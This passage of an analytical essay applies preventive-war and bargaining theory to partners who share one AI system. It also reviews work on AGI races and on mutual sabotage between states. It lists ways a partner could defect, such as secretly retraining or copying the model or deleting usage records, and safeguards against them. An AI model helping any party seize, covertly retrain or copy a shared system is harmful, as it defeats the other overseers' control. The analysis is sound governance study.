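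Critch and Russell say that such agreements could help negotiations if the principals remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled. They leave the case where principals keep some active control over the system, which is the case that matters here, for later work. Suppose Bob sees a red cake and can force the robot to cut it in half, at a cost to himself of 15. He will do it, because he would end up with 5 instead of nothing. If the loser always does this, the winner gets 20 and the loser 5. Before seeing the cake, each then expects only 18.5 from a bet that nobody can enforce, less than the 20 each would get if the cake were always cut in half.

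They could do better by limiting the bet. If the robot always leaves the loser a slice worth 5, the loser gains nothing by interfering. If the winner values the rest at 28, each expects 25.7, which is less than they would expect from the full bet but well above 20. Partners who cannot bind themselves completely could likewise set a minimum for each principal's influence, which would have to be worth at least as much as that principal could gain by defecting.

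Critch lists other gaps in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. The rule does not guarantee that each principal does better than it would without an agreement, since a policy that serves one principal and ignores the other also satisfies the rule. To win a larger weight, principals may exaggerate how well they could do alone. Their options outside the agreement can also change once the system is running, and a principal whose options improve can demand new terms, much as a rising state can.

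### What would count as a strike

The comparison with war depends on what a principal can do to the system and to its partners.

| Between states | Between principals who share an AI |
|---|---|
| Preventive attack | Seizing sole control, secretly retraining the system to favour one side, or sabotaging it |
| Cost of war | Damage to the system, lost benefits of sharing, legal penalties and retaliation |
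| Visible arming | Building a separate data centre or a rival system |
| Hidden arming | Copying the model, or keeping a secret means of access |
| Lasting victory | Control that the other principals cannot reverse |

Seizing control of the system is closest to war in the bargaining models, because the winner takes the whole prize. Sabotage destroys much of the prize, so it makes sense mainly for a principal that expects to get very little of it later. Secret retraining has no close military equivalent, because the system would go on working and the partner might not learn for years that it had lost.

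A principal can also withdraw its money, data or computing power. This breaks the bargain without taking the partner's share, and the damage depends on what each side can do alone. Critch and Russell worry that nations unable to agree on a joint system would race to build separate ones, leaving less time to make them safe. Abraham, Kavner and Moon model such a race between two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They find that cooperation becomes more stable when both countries think the risks of hurrying outweigh the advantage of being first. Partners who both fear a race should therefore be slower to withdraw, but the threat of a race will do little to hold the partnership together if one of them expects to win.

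### States with rival AI projects

Several authors have applied preventive war theory to AI, but they write about states with separate, competing projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. A state that expected a rival to reach AGI first might fear a sudden and permanent loss of power.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios for such a war. They concluded that its probability is low in absolute terms, and that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter, quotes the four variables in their framework:

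- the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including excessive demands that it might make once it is stronger

All four have counterparts in the older theories. The last includes Fearon's point that a declining state may fear an attack less than the peace it will have to accept. Burdette and Demelash consider the danger greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a lagging state has time to catch up.

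The finding about monopolies agrees with Copeland's view that the strongest state is the most likely to attack first. A state that already has AGI has an advantage to lose, and may have a good chance of success if it attacks. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a rival that can already retaliate and may be about to become much stronger.

Fearon doubts that the shift in power would be as large as many people fear. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues), a 2025 collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that AGI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power in one blow, an attacker would need thousands of steps to go right, with no chance to rehearse them under real conditions. Even a perfect missile defence could not guarantee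 safety, because an enemy might smuggle bombs into the country. A state without AGI that could still destroy some of its rival's cities would therefore remain very dangerous to invade, even if the rival's economy had grown enormously.

Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of disaster, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. If he is right, a nuclear state that falls behind in AI loses less than it fears and has less reason to attack early.

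But Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends more on leaders' expectations about AGI than on what it can do. He expects major wars to remain easier to deter than limited attacks, because the losses they would bring are obvious. Threats of retaliation will have little effect on a government that thinks it can sabotage a laboratory or corrupt a model without anyone proving who did it.

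Mueller also notes that defences deter poorly if an attacker loses almost nothing by trying. Suppose an attempt uses up 1 unit of resources and has a 5% chance of bringing a gain worth 50. The average gain is 2.5 units, so the attempt is worthwhile even though it will usually fail. This differs importantly from the bargaining models, in which the losses from war are usually what make a bargain possible.

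### Threats of mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that threats of sabotage could restrain the AI race, an arrangement it calls "mutually assured AI malfunction". *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes the arrangement as one in which rivals would respond with preventive sabotage if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI on its own. Ideally, the sabotage would never happen, because no state would make a bid it expected to fail.

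As in the hidden-arming model, the threat can work only if each state can see what the other is doing. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that China could follow American projects closely, because the projects' security probably would not keep Chinese intelligence services out. But it also says that influential people in China may doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. If they were wrong, China might see the work and still not recognise the danger.

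Another difficulty is retaliation. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might happily accept an exchange of sabotage, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. This makes the losing state's threat of sabotage more believable, but it also gives that state a reason to attack even when its rival has made no bid for dominance. Such an attack would be an ordinary preventive strike. Retaliation against the attacker's AI projects would not be enough to deter it, and harsher retaliation could start a larger war.

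The arrangement also requires each state to remain vulnerable. Mueller doubts that this would be simple for the United States, whose AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite, making that industry better able to survive attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. These policies can conflict, since a state that protects its AI projects thoroughly may frighten a rival that was relying on being able to stop them.

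*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks et al. and Burdette et al. at opposite extremes on the likelihood of preventive conflict. History cannot settle the dispute because there has been no earlier race to AGI.

### What carries over to a shared system

Critch's papers consist of proofs and invented examples, and the works on rival projects rely on scenarios, models and arguments. None of them reports how often principals who share an AI have broken their agreements, so the comparison with states has to rest on whether the same incentives are present.

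The threshold for war should have an equivalent among principals who share an AI, because it depends on what each side can gain by force, whatever form the force takes. By this reasoning, a partner is most likely to seize the system if it controls the servers now but expects to lose them soon. A weaker partner is more likely to withdraw or try sabotage.

Courts can change a declining side's calculation by penalizing whichever side breaks an agreement, which is rarely possible between states. In the two-period example, the declining side could expect 1.5 from fighting today and at most 1.4 from peace. If a court would impose a penalty of 0.06 for breaking the agreement, fighting today would be worth only 1.44. The rising side would face the same penalty if it broke the agreement later, so the declining side could hold out for 0.06 more in the second period, raising the value of its best peace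 to 1.46. A small penalty is enough because it makes fighting early less attractive and limits what the rising side can demand later.

The penalty works only if a court can still collect it. Patell and Guest observe that what is a very large sum today might seem trivial if powerful AI brought enormous economic growth. A fine that would deter a company now might not deter it once it had sole control of such a system. Patell and Guest also warn that a government's intentions can change when its leaders do, or as great power comes within reach. A sincere promise from a partner's current managers may therefore be unreliable in ten years.

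Partners may therefore do better to limit what each can do than to rely on punishment afterwards. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for actions that would make it difficult or impossible for a state to turn powerful AI against its adversaries. Principals could build similar limits into a shared system from the start, for example by requiring all of them to approve any retraining, or by dividing the access codes so that none can move the model alone. States can rarely do this, since no treaty can put a country's population under joint control. The safeguards also need to cover copies, because a partner with a complete copy of the model could ignore the restrictions on the original.

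Copying also makes hidden defection harder to deter, because making a copy takes few resources. In the hidden-arming model, if a principal could gain a hundred times what it put into making a secret copy, its partners would need a 99% chance of detecting the copy to be sure of deterring it. But partners can monitor a shared system more easily than a foreign weapons programme, since they can keep joint records of who has used and changed it. The records would also protect an innocent partner, while a principal that deleted them could face the same suspicion that Iraq did.

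Fearon's reassurance about nuclear weapons applies less well to a shared AI. A nuclear state that falls behind can still protect its most important interests, but a principal that loses its influence over a shared system may have no comparable protection. Partners could each keep the power to shut the system down, which would give the weakest partner some protection. But each could then threaten a shutdown to extract concessions, and the partner that depended least on the system would have the advantage. The power to shut down the shared system also does not protect against a secret copy running elsewhere.

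Rates of war are the least useful part of the record for this purpose. Four differences could make defection more common than war:

- It may cost very little and risk no lives.
- It may take minutes, which leaves no time to renegotiate.
- The partner may never find out who did it, or that it happened.
- The loser may never recover, unlike the defeated countries that Organski and Kugler studied.

Other differences could make it rarer. Partners usually choose each other, which neighbouring states cannot do. Partners can also sign contracts, appoint outside auditors and sue, and a company that cheats one partner may have trouble finding another. Nobody can work out the net effect without data, so figures such as the 12% of nuclear programmes that rivals struck in peacetime are not even rough estimates for a shared AI. Nor are the refusal rates from Tingley's experiment, in which the declining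 player could not hide a refusal, rewrite the rules or take the other player to court.

### One bargain between companies

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows how two companies with claims on the same AI models can revise their terms when their relative power changes. Microsoft had supplied money and computing power in return for rights to use OpenAI's technology. Under the earlier terms, those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. Microsoft could therefore lose access to the most valuable models at a time OpenAI chose.

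Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 28 October 2025. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

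In bargaining-model terms, the agreement made a feared shift in power less abrupt and required someone other than the rising partner to confirm part of it. Microsoft could plan for a date instead of waiting for a declaration. The freedom to work with others left each company less exposed if the other defected, but it also made leaving easier.

The case does not show that fear of decline would otherwise have led either company to break the agreement. Both had lawyers and investors, as well as a lot of ongoing business to protect, and OpenAI wanted Microsoft's consent to a corporate restructuring. They were also dividing rights to use and sell models, which are easier to specify in a contract than how much weight a single system should give each principal's wishes.
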